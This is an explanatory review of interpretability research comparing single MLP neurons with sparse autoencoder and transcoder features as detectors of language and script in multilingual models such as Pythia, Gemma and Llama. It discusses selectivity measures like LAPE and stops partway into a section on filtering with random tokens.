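# Language-identity features from sparse autoencoders compared with single neurons

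## Neurons, dictionary features and what it takes to compare them

Multilingual language models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, contain internal units that respond mostly to text in one language or script. Some of these units are neurons, which are part of the model's architecture. Others are dictionary features, which a second network learns from the model's internal activity after the model is trained. A unit that responded only to French would help explain how a model keeps to one language, and would give engineers a way to switch it to another. Many researchers expect dictionary features to be more specific to one language than neurons are. Published comparisons disagree, partly because they compare different things.

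### The residual stream, the MLP block and the neuron

Llama and Gemma are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each computes something and adds it on. The running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

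$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block in layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ the output of the MLP block. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

Inside the MLP block, the vector is mapped to a wider hidden layer, and each coordinate of that layer is a neuron. In the Llama and Gemma families, a neuron's value is the product $h_j = \sigma(g_j)\,u_j$, where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are two weighted sums of the input and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each neuron has a fixed output vector $w_j$, and the block's output is the sum of $h_j w_j$ over all neurons. A neuron therefore detects a pattern in the input and adds $w_j$ to the output in proportion to the match.

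Since $h_j$ can be positive or negative, one neuron can write in two opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that strong positive and strong negative activations also come from two different, nearly perpendicular input patterns. They therefore count every neuron as two units, one per sign. A study that combines the signs may find no clear pattern in a neuron that contains two fairly clean detectors.

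### Why a dictionary might separate languages better

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Switching that neuron off to suppress Korean would also disturb the model's processing of citations.

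The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition. This is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, with overlap between combinations. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. If Korean has its own direction, spread over many neurons, no single neuron will cleanly represent Korean. A method that looks for a very large set of directions, with only a few active on any token, could still find that direction. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) start from this argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They use sparse autoencoders because polysemantic neurons make it hard to isolate one language.

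Bricken and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the argument, which is that polysemanticity does not require superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, equally common, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Its activation is identical for A and B, so no dictionary given only that activation could tell them apart.

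Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, disputes the premise more directly. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may compute a relation between them, something like "fashionable", rather than store two unrelated concepts for lack of room. Splitting the neuron into two directions would lose that relation. Claflin took a dictionary for the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a component that models combinations of features. This cut the reconstruction error by 41.3%, so the plain dictionary was missing something. But most of the gain came from linear combinations, which Claflin grants a much larger dictionary might learn by itself. The behavioural tests covered formality and emotion, not whether neurons that mix a language with something else compute such a relation.

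### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector $x$ from the model, expands it into a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds $x$ from the few that are not:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the SAE's own activation function. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The word "feature" has looser uses in the field, but a dictionary feature is exactly this pair. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping most activations at zero, and dictionaries differ in how they do the second part:

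- The L1 version, which Bricken and colleagues used, sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest.
- JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta$ and zeroes anything below it. The penalty then counts how many features are active, whatever their size.

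A feature for French should be active on nearly every token of a French document, but the sparsity pressure in training works against features that are active so often. In a TopK dictionary with $k = 32$, a French feature has to be among the 32 active features on token after token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) adds a second penalty specifically for high-frequency features. This pressure probably has little effect on a feature for a language that is rare in the dictionary's training text, since that feature is rarely active overall, but it does affect a feature for English.

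A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed it in 2024 as a wider, sparsely active replacement for an MLP block. It takes the block's input $x$ and predicts the block's output $y$, so training minimises $\lVert y - \hat{y}(f(x))\rVert^2$. It therefore decomposes the computation the block performs, rather than a state of the model as an SAE does. A skip transcoder adds a linear term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, to capture the linear part of that computation.

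The choice of target affects what the dictionary finds. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, so a dictionary can be checked against them. The transcoder's directions were 52.6% closer to the true vectors than the SAE's, by cosine similarity, and its final error was 3.8 times lower. Ordinary models lack this built-in sparsity, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

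A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature that reads from one layer write to that layer and to all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, substitute one for all the MLP blocks of a model in order to follow a computation from layer to layer. In the notation of Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$ is

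$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

where $z_\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell$. One feature can thus stand for something that an ordinary transcoder would have to learn again at every layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features across 13 public transcoders are near-copies of single neurons, with both the input pattern and the output direction closely aligned to those of one neuron. On the Gemma 3 models these copies were a minority of the dictionary, but in late layers they made up 57.9% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model. Late layers are also where Andrylie and colleagues find many of their language-specific features, so some comparisons between a late transcoder feature and a neuron may be between a neuron and its own near-copy. In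 one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron, rather like the same neuron with a higher threshold. A copy could look more selective for a language just because it is active less often.

Some of the features that are not copies are real gains. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found a transcoder feature that responded to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, but they found almost no neurons that did. Yet a classifier using single neurons detected the phrases almost perfectly, with a mean AUC of 0.988 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). High accuracy at telling French from German is likewise weak evidence that a unit is dedicated to French. Shabalin and Piotrowski's data were mostly English, and they did not extend the analysis to SAEs on the residual stream.

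### The public dictionaries

Training a dictionary is expensive, so most language studies use one of a few public sets.

| Dictionary | Model | What it reads | Type and size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; some layers of 27B | Attention outputs, MLP outputs, residual stream | JumpReLU, 16K to 1M features | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text; mainly English |
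| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | The same three places, plus transcoders on every layer and CLTs for the 270M and 1B models | JumpReLU, 16K to 1M features | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; chat data for the chat models |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer and sublayer | TopK, 32K and 128K features | Mostly English |
| EleutherAI's SAEs | Llama 3.2 1B | MLP outputs, every layer | TopK with k = 32, 131K features | RedPajama v2, multilingual |

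*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first set, but the description of its text as mainly English comes from Andrylie and colleagues. EleutherAI published its dictionary without a model card, and the details given here also come from Andrylie and colleagues. Google DeepMind's team has since deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

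The last column of the table matters because a dictionary learns only from its own training text, whereas a neuron is shaped by everything the model read. A dictionary trained on little Thai is less likely to learn a feature for Thai. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which uses Gemma Scope and Llama Scope as baselines, most SAEs have English-only training data. To isolate the effect of training language, the paper compares pairs of SAEs with identical designs trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, one of each pair on English and the other on many languages. It tests how well they can steer a model into a chosen output language. On Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual dictionaries did better on every reported measure of language control and text quality. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were smaller and mainly in text quality rather than in getting the language right. A poor result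 for an English-trained dictionary may therefore be due to its training text.

### Four things a "language feature" can follow

A unit that is active on Russian text and little else could be responding to the Cyrillic script, common Russian words, the language of the passage so far, or the language of the next word. All four occur together in ordinary Russian documents, so distinguishing between them requires text in which some occur without the others.

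Script is the easiest to vary. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote sentences from Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, then searched again for language-associated MLP neurons and SAE features, using an entropy score that is low for units active mainly in one language. For both neurons and features, the units found with native text were largely different from those found with romanised text. The overlap was typically below 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, and overlap with the English units was close to zero. The same split appeared in 8B and 9B models that could translate the romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand that text does not explain it.

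However, romanising a sentence also changes nearly all of its tokens, so the experiment cannot fully separate script from vocabulary. A second test by Verma and colleagues kept the words but shuffled their order. Most units remained, with overlap often above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script. This is more consistent with units that respond to script or individual words than with units that respond to grammar. Harrasse and colleagues report a similar result from CLTs, where early-layer features that look specific to a language often respond to single tokens.

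Evidence from Serbian seems to point the other way. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the two versions of a sentence share no tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) reports that they still activate highly overlapping SAE features, more alike than those for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script. The two findings are probably compatible. Verma and colleagues looked only at the few units selected for being tied to one language, while the Serbian comparison included features that carry the content of the sentence. Models' training data also contains a good deal of real Serbian in both alphabets, which is less likely to be true of machine-romanised Hindi. Neither result shows that a script-independent "Serbian" unit exists.

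In translation, the context and the next word can be in different languages, as when an English prompt asks for a French sentence. Harrasse and colleagues found some early features that mark the language of the upcoming word in particular settings, such as just after the opening quotation mark in a prompt asking for the opposite of "men", but these features did not appear consistently. The output language depended more on a small set of very frequently active features in the last layers. A unit that detects French input perfectly might therefore do nothing to produce French output, so a comparison has to specify whether it is about detecting the input language or producing the output language.

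### What a fair comparison holds equal

When a study reports that features are better than neurons at isolating or switching a language, we can attribute the advantage to the dictionary only if the study treated features and neurons the same way in all other respects.

Comparing neurons with SAE features requires using the same data to select both. According to *LangFIR* (2026), earlier SAE methods typically find language features with parallel text, the same sentences in many languages, while its own method uses only monolingual text. Parallel text holds the meaning fixed. Without it, a set of French recipes and German news reports will turn up cooking units along with French ones. The comparison also needs a comparable rule for when a unit counts as active, because a feature below its threshold is exactly zero, whereas a gated neuron almost never is. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping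 only about the 64 strongest neurons per token, after the split by sign. With that treatment, the strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but neurons did noticeably worse over the full range of activations. The full range matters for language because a language unit has to be right on ordinary tokens as well as on the few that activate it most strongly.

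Neurons and features are hard to match in number because a hundred of each is not the same share of the layer. One MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neurons after the split by sign, while a typical dictionary for it has about 262,000 features, often with two or more for the same neuron. Features also vary between training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice with different random seeds, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. A claim about a particular French feature is therefore safer if the feature also appears in a second training run.

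Comparisons between neurons and features should also match the size of the edit, measured as the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. Studies often set a unit to some multiple of its highest activation, but the same multiple can produce edits of very different sizes. Gemma Scope's feature directions all have length one, while the length of a neuron's output vector is learned in training.

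Tuning one method more than the other can reverse the result of a comparison. In a comparison on English subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found neurons somewhat less efficient than SAE features under a standard method for scoring each unit's influence. A better scoring method closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLP blocks with only their strongest neurons, the replacement preserved the model's predictions less well than a transcoder did, but it did better than the transcoder after they trained one linear correction. Choosing a layer is also a form of tuning, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* offers a rule that avoids trying every layer. The rule is to build a vector for each language, measure how much of the variation among those vectors lies along a single shared direction,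 and edit where the shared and distinct parts are in balance. A study could apply this rule to both neurons and SAE features so that neither gets a longer search.

Studies most often fail to match location. They usually compare neurons inside an MLP block with SAE features in the residual stream, and these differ in much more than the dictionary. A neuron controls one small term in what a single layer adds to the residual stream. A residual-stream direction carries whatever the embedding and all earlier layers have written along it, and every later layer reads from it. When Lieberum and colleagues put SAE reconstructions back into Gemma 2, errors of roughly the same relative size damaged the model's predictions more in the residual stream than in a single MLP or attention output. If a residual-stream feature switches the language better than a neuron, its location may be the reason. One control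 is to test a residual-stream direction that needs no dictionary, such as the average activation on French text minus the average on other text.

The mismatch can also put neurons at a disadvantage. Some earlier work used the coordinates of the MLP's output as its "neurons", although the nonlinearity acts on the hidden layer and gives only the hidden coordinates a special status. Arora and colleagues found that moving the comparison to the hidden layer made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller. Andrylie and colleagues come closer to a match than most, since their SAEs read MLP outputs and their neurons sit in the same blocks, but their neurons still come before the final projection and their features after it. Because each neuron has a fixed output vector, one can be converted into the other, and both kinds of edit can be measured in the same units.

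## A French neuron and an Arabic-script feature in small models

The first detailed studies of individual language units appeared in 2023 and used models that were tiny even then. One study found a neuron that responds almost only to French. Another found a dictionary feature for Arabic script in a model where no neuron came close to matching it. The two results come from different models, and only the Arabic-script study compared features with neurons in the same model, so they are not quite enough to show that some languages have their own neuron while others appear only in a dictionary.

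### The French neuron

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models from EleutherAI's open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and all trained on the same text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations, and limited each probe to k neurons. With k = 1, training a probe amounts to finding the one neuron that best predicts the property.

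For language, they used about 28,000 passages of 512 tokens from the proceedings of the European Parliament, in nine languages. The probe predicted whether a passage was French from each neuron's average activation over it. A neuron that responded only to French nouns would also score well on this test, so they then recorded activations token by token. In the smallest model, which has 12,288 neurons, they found one that was active on French tokens and very little else. Pythia's MLP blocks have no gate, and their activation function lets almost no negative values through, so each neuron acts as one detector rather than a pair of detectors with opposite signs, as occurs in Llama and Gemma.

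Gurnee and colleagues then fixed this neuron at zero on every token. The loss on French passages rose by 8% on average, a large increase for one neuron out of 12,288, while the loss on other text barely changed.

The French neuron also fires outside French text, on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France, so ablating it would probably disturb some English passages about France. Gurnee and colleagues think the neuron is monosemantic but stress how hard this is to prove, because a random sample of text will miss anything rare that also activates it. Looking only at the strongest activations is also unreliable. For another neuron in the same model, 16 of the 20 strongest activations fall on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", but over a wider range of text that neuron responds to many unrelated phrases.

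The paper acknowledges that its parliamentary text is a further weakness. A neuron that responds only to parliamentary French would get the same probe score as one that responds to French in general. Style alone cannot explain how the probe told French from German, however, because the text in all nine languages has the same formal style.

### The German neuron

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, looked for a German neuron in the same 70-million-parameter model. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, and fitted a single threshold to separate the two. The best neuron, number 669 in layer 3, reached an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are German with the share of German examples that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) This is weaker evidence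 than the French result that the neuron responds to only one language, because German was compared only with English. A neuron that responds to both Dutch and German, or to any non-English text, could have scored just as well.

They also ablated the neuron differently, setting it to its average value on English text instead of zero. This keeps any constant contribution that later layers rely on and removes only the signal that the text is German. The loss on German rose by over 10%, but because the ablations differed, this does not mean that the German neuron matters more than the French one.

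Quirke and colleagues also worked out what the neuron does, by separating two routes to the output:

- **The direct route** runs straight from the neuron to the scores for the next token. Along it, the neuron raises the scores of common German tokens and leaves common English ones almost unchanged.
- **The indirect route** runs through later layers. Some neurons there complete common German three-token sequences, but only if the German neuron is active.

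On 189 such sequences, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss. The team chose those sequences because they depended on the neuron, so the result is weak evidence about German text in general.

For the comparison with features, the most useful result is that a unit can detect a language very well while contributing almost nothing to how the model handles that language. EleutherAI published copies of Pythia saved at many points during training, and across these copies 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 for German at some point. Most lost that ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. Even neuron 669 had little effect at first. Its F1 score reached 0.9 by the 13th saved copy, but ablating it in the 20th raised the loss on German by only 0.4%.

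### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations and examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Because the dictionary was trained on the neurons' own activations, its features and the neurons describe the same vector, and few later studies compare the two at such closely matched locations.

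To check a feature for Arabic script, they needed an independent test of whether a piece of text is in that script. They used the ratio between the probability of a string $s$ in Arabic-script text and its probability in the training data as a whole. Bayes' rule turns this into something easy to compute:

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

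Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, gives Arabic script its own ranges. Bricken and colleagues therefore set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character of $s$ falls in those ranges and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so with natural logarithms the score is about 6.6 for an Arabic string and about −16 for anything else, which makes it effectively a yes-or-no test. For tokens that hold only part of a character, the team instead measured how often each one occurs in Arabic script.

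The feature is highly specific by this test. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which it is active, roughly 600 times the base rate. This share rises from 25% at the feature's weakest activations to 98% at activations above 5. Some of the weak activations may be dictionary errors, but they also have less effect on the output.

The feature is less good at covering all Arabic text. It misses the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic-script feature fires. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature fires only on the second, and yet another feature covers the first. Its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the test over 40 million tokens. Anyone who wanted to remove Arabic script from this model would have to ablate several features.

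Bricken and colleagues multiplied the feature's direction through the model's remaining weights to see which next tokens it favours. Most tokens score near zero, but a small separate group, largely Arabic characters and pieces of them, scores much higher. Subtracting the feature from the activations made Arabic tokens harder to predict and full stops slightly easier. When the team held the feature at its maximum as the model continued "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the output changed to match the feature. These results are stronger evidence than the feature's activations, because the dictionary was trained only on the model's activations, not on their effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues show the effect of subtracting the feature only token by token, so they give no average rise in loss to compare with the 8% for the French neuron.

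### Looking for a neuron that matches

A dictionary could simply have rediscovered an unusually clean neuron. Bricken and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

First, the researchers searched the 20 strongest activations of every neuron for Arabic script. Only one neuron had any, and it had a single example, alongside 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. Second, they examined the neuron weights that make up the feature's direction. Twenty-seven neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest weights are all negative. Third, they looked for the neuron whose activation best tracks the feature's. They found neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic script making up a small part. Russian and Korean tokens are among those it promotes most. The paper describes its similarity to the Arabic feature as more than zero but minimal.

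The Hebrew feature in the same dictionary gave a similar result. Its correlation with the equivalent test for Hebrew script is lower, at 0.55, partly because a second feature handles the first half of split Hebrew characters. The best-matching neuron is again number 489, with a correlation of 0.1, and no neuron has Hebrew among its strongest examples.

The Arabic and Hebrew features both reappeared when the team trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a new dictionary to it. Their closest matches had correlations of 0.91 and 0.92, respectively. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation with the closest match was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons, so features were more reproducible than neurons in this model.

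Neel Nanda, a co-author of both neuron papers, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. About 4% of the features could each be explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. Near-copies of neurons were therefore rare in this model, whereas they make up much of the activity of late-layer transcoders in Gemma 3.

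Bricken and colleagues' comparison shows that no single neuron matches the feature, but they did not test small groups of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues showed that three polysemantic neurons can together pick out the phrase "social security" almost perfectly. A probe using five or ten of the 512 neurons might have detected Arabic script well too.

### Why French got a neuron and Arabic did not

The two teams' reasoning about superposition seems to conflict. Bricken and colleagues remark that languages suit superposition because a passage is rarely in two languages at once, so their overlapping directions seldom interfere. Gurnee and colleagues expected French to be a poor fit, because detecting it means adding up many small pieces of evidence, which produces a signal that is more continuous than binary. Overlap does more damage to a continuous signal, since a weak French signal looks like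 interference from something else.

Distinguishing script from language resolves most of the disagreement. A single Arabic character is enough to identify the script, so a model can represent "Arabic script" as an on/off feature and tolerate overlap with other features. French is harder to identify because it shares its alphabet with English and many letter sequences with Spanish and Italian. On this account, French should be more likely than Arabic script to get a dedicated neuron, which is what the studies found.

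More ordinary explanations are possible. Arabic script was rare in the training text, and Gurnee and colleagues note that in toy models the most important properties get their own neurons. The model in the Arabic study also had only 512 neurons, while the one in the French study had 24 times as many. In Bricken and colleagues' model, a smaller dictionary with only 512 features, the same as the number of neurons, already contained a French feature and a German one. They did not report how closely those features match individual neurons, which would help show whether the difference comes from the language or the model.

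### Script is easier to isolate than language

The Arabic feature also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which are different languages in the same script, so it is not specific to Arabic. The experiment did not require the model to distinguish these languages, and the Unicode test could not have detected it if the model did.

The same dictionary has a feature that responds to base64, which encodes data as strings of ordinary letters and digits and so has no alphabet of its own. The feature's correlation with the character-based test falls to 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test, which also accepts other kinds of code string. They point out that a token such as "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French, whereas an Arabic character is rarely ambiguous in this way. Similar ambiguity occurs throughout French and English. The word "die", for example,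 is an article in German and a verb in English, and only the surrounding text shows which is meant. A French neuron has to use that context, while an Arabic-script feature can rely mostly on recognising tokens.

Some script features reflect the tokenizer even more directly. The tokenizer usually splits a Tamil character into two tokens, and the 512-feature dictionary has one feature for the first half and another for the second. Each feature makes the other's tokens more likely, so the two alternate through a Tamil passage. They mainly track which half comes next, though they are in a sense specific to Tamil.

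A feature this close to token identity might reflect the training text more than anything the model has learned. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling their transformer's weights and training a dictionary on the result. The dictionary contained many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. This is fairly reassuring, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores fail to separate trained models from random ones. A clean response to Arabic tokens is weak evidence by itself, so the case for the Arabic feature rests more on its effect on the output.

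The difference between distinctive and shared scripts persists in larger models. In Verma and colleagues' word-shuffling test, the SAE features of Llama 3.2 1B changed more for several Latin-script languages than for languages with a distinctive script, while the neurons stayed steady for both. Features for languages that share an alphabet seem to depend partly on local word patterns, so the clear result for Arabic script is a poor predictor of how well an SAE will isolate French or Italian.

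### What small models can show about large ones

A one-layer model has no later layers, so a feature can affect only the next token, and it does so almost linearly. Detecting Arabic is practically the same as producing it in such a model, so the Arabic study provides no evidence about translation, where the input and output languages differ. But the 70-million-parameter Pythia has six layers, and much of its German neuron's effect passes through neurons in later layers.

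The comparison also puts neurons at a disadvantage because the layer has only 512 of them, and a layer with thousands has more room for neurons that each respond to one thing. A member of Bricken and colleagues' team rated units without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that he could not even guess what it responded to, while the median feature scored 12.

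But a clean neuron matters less in a bigger model. Ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, compared with 8% in the smallest Pythia model. The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. With only two data points, the match may be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if larger models spread the same work over more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also saw some properties gain a dedicated neuron as models grew, while others seemed to split among several more specialised neurons. Later studies of larger models therefore look for sets of language-specific neurons rather than a single one.

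Dependence on script may also change with model size. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, the overlap between the features for the same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic letters rises from 0.50 in a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the 27-billion-parameter one. The overlap for unrelated sentences across the two scripts falls from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the margin due to shared content grows from 0.08 to 0.44. The exact values are rough because they come from only 30 sets of sentences, but the trend is strong. It suggests that script matters more to the representation as a whole in very small models than in larger ones. This may not hold for language-specific units, which Verma and colleagues found were still tied to script in their largest models.

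## How selectively neurons and features respond to one language

A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the sparse autoencoders trained on it have millions of features, so nobody can inspect them one by one as Gurnee and colleagues did with Pythia's French neuron. Later studies record every unit's activations on text in several languages and keep the units that score highest on some measure of selectivity. Different measures select different units, so the number of "French features" in a study depends heavily on the measure.

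### Counting how often a unit is active

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, they find the share of tokens $p_k$ on which it is active in text in language $k$. They then rescale these shares to add up to 1 and take the entropy of the result:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

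A unit that is active in only one language has an entropy of zero. Three invented units and three languages show how the measure behaves:

| Unit | Active on English tokens | Active on French tokens | Active on Korean tokens | Rescaled shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 5% | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.64 |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.64 |

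Unit A is fairly specific to French, while unit B's entropy is close to ln 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three languages. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of languages, about 1.9 for A and 3.0 for B.

Unit C has the same entropy as A but is active on only one French token in 250. To exclude such units, Tang and colleagues also require a neuron's share of active tokens in at least one language to reach the 95th percentile of all measured shares. In Llama 2 70B this cut-off was 0.505, so a neuron had to be active on about half of the tokens in some language. From the neurons that pass, they select those with the lowest entropy, amounting to 1% of neurons.

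LAPE ignores how strongly a unit is active, which is a particular problem for gated neurons. Andrylie and colleagues, who use LAPE neurons as a baseline, count a neuron with value $\sigma(g_j)\,u_j$ as active whenever its gate $\sigma(g_j)$ is above zero, whatever the value of $u_j$. A neuron whose gate is slightly open on half of all text and wide open on French would have a high entropy, so LAPE would reject it. This problem affects features less because their weakest activations are exactly zero.

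### 540 features out of two million

Andrylie and colleagues adapted LAPE to dictionary features, using Llama 3.2 1B and EleutherAI's SAEs. The original cut-off was no use for features, which are active much less often than neurons. The 95th percentile of their activation shares was 0.0007, a floor so low that it excludes almost nothing. The adapted method, SAE-LAPE, has three steps:

1. Keep a feature only if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples.
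2. Assign it to every language in which its share of active tokens is at least half of its highest share.
3. Call it language-specific if it now belongs to exactly one language.

Across 15 languages, 540 of about two million features counted as language-specific, or roughly one in 4,000. Another 503 features belonged to two or more languages, and related languages such as Russian and Bulgarian shared many of them. Most of the language-specific features are in the middle and late layers, where LAPE also finds most of the model's language-specific neurons. Features shared by nine or more languages are mostly in the early and middle layers.

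The second step applies a sharp cutoff to selectivity, which is a matter of degree. A feature that is active on 40% of French tokens counts as French if it is active on 19% of Spanish tokens, but as shared if it is active on 21%. The step also compares the top language with each of the others separately rather than with all of them together. A feature that is active on 60% of Turkish tokens and on 25% of the tokens in each of the other 14 languages would therefore count as Turkish, although its entropy of 2.67 is close to the maximum of 2.71 for 15 languages.

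The choice of text may also have influenced the result. Andrylie and colleagues combined three datasets: FLORES+, which has the same sentences in every language, and two sets of sentence pairs, PAWS-X and XNLI, which cover only some of the 15 languages. Their Korean text came from FLORES+ and PAWS-X, their Thai text from FLORES+ and XNLI, and their Portuguese text from FLORES+ alone. Some of the difference between Korean and Thai could therefore come from subject or style. Requiring a feature to be active in 98% of examples limits this problem, since a feature for one style would probably be inactive on much of the FLORES+ text.

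The number of language-specific features varies widely between languages. Andrylie and colleagues list 5 for Spanish, 13 for German, 26 for Russian and 37 for Vietnamese. The dictionary was trained on text in five languages: English (74%), German, Spanish, French and Italian. All five have fewer language-specific features than the other ten languages, though one might expect them to have more.

A likely reason is that a dictionary divides a language more finely when it has been trained on more of it. A dictionary trained on a great deal of Spanish may have separate features for articles, verb endings and common phrases, each active in fewer than 98% of Spanish examples. A language that was rare in training may get only a few broad features, which are active on nearly any text in that language. Andrylie and colleagues suggest this splitting for English, and it would fit the other four languages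 too. If so, a low count may mean that the dictionary represents a language in more detail.

### Measuring how strongly a feature responds

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use the strength of a feature's activation instead of its frequency. Their score for feature $s$ and language $L$ is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

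where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation on text in language $L$ and $\gamma_s^L$ is the average of its mean activations in the other languages. They calculated $\nu$ from 100 parallel sentences in each of ten languages, using residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In most languages, one feature in a layer scored far above all the others. In some languages the second-ranked feature also had a high score, while a randomly chosen feature scored close to zero.

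Because $\gamma$ is an average over the other nine languages, a feature can score high even if it also responds strongly to a close relative of the target language. Suppose one feature has a mean activation of 10 on Spanish, 9 on French and 0 on the other eight languages. Its score for Spanish is 10 − 1 = 9. A second feature with a mean of 8 on Spanish and 0 on everything else scores 8, so the less selective feature ranks higher. Something like this happened in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the feature that ranked second for French was also one of the top two for Spanish.

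The score also has no natural threshold. It ranks features, so every language has a top feature, even if that feature is poor. Deng and colleagues usually use the top two.

### Filtering with random tokens

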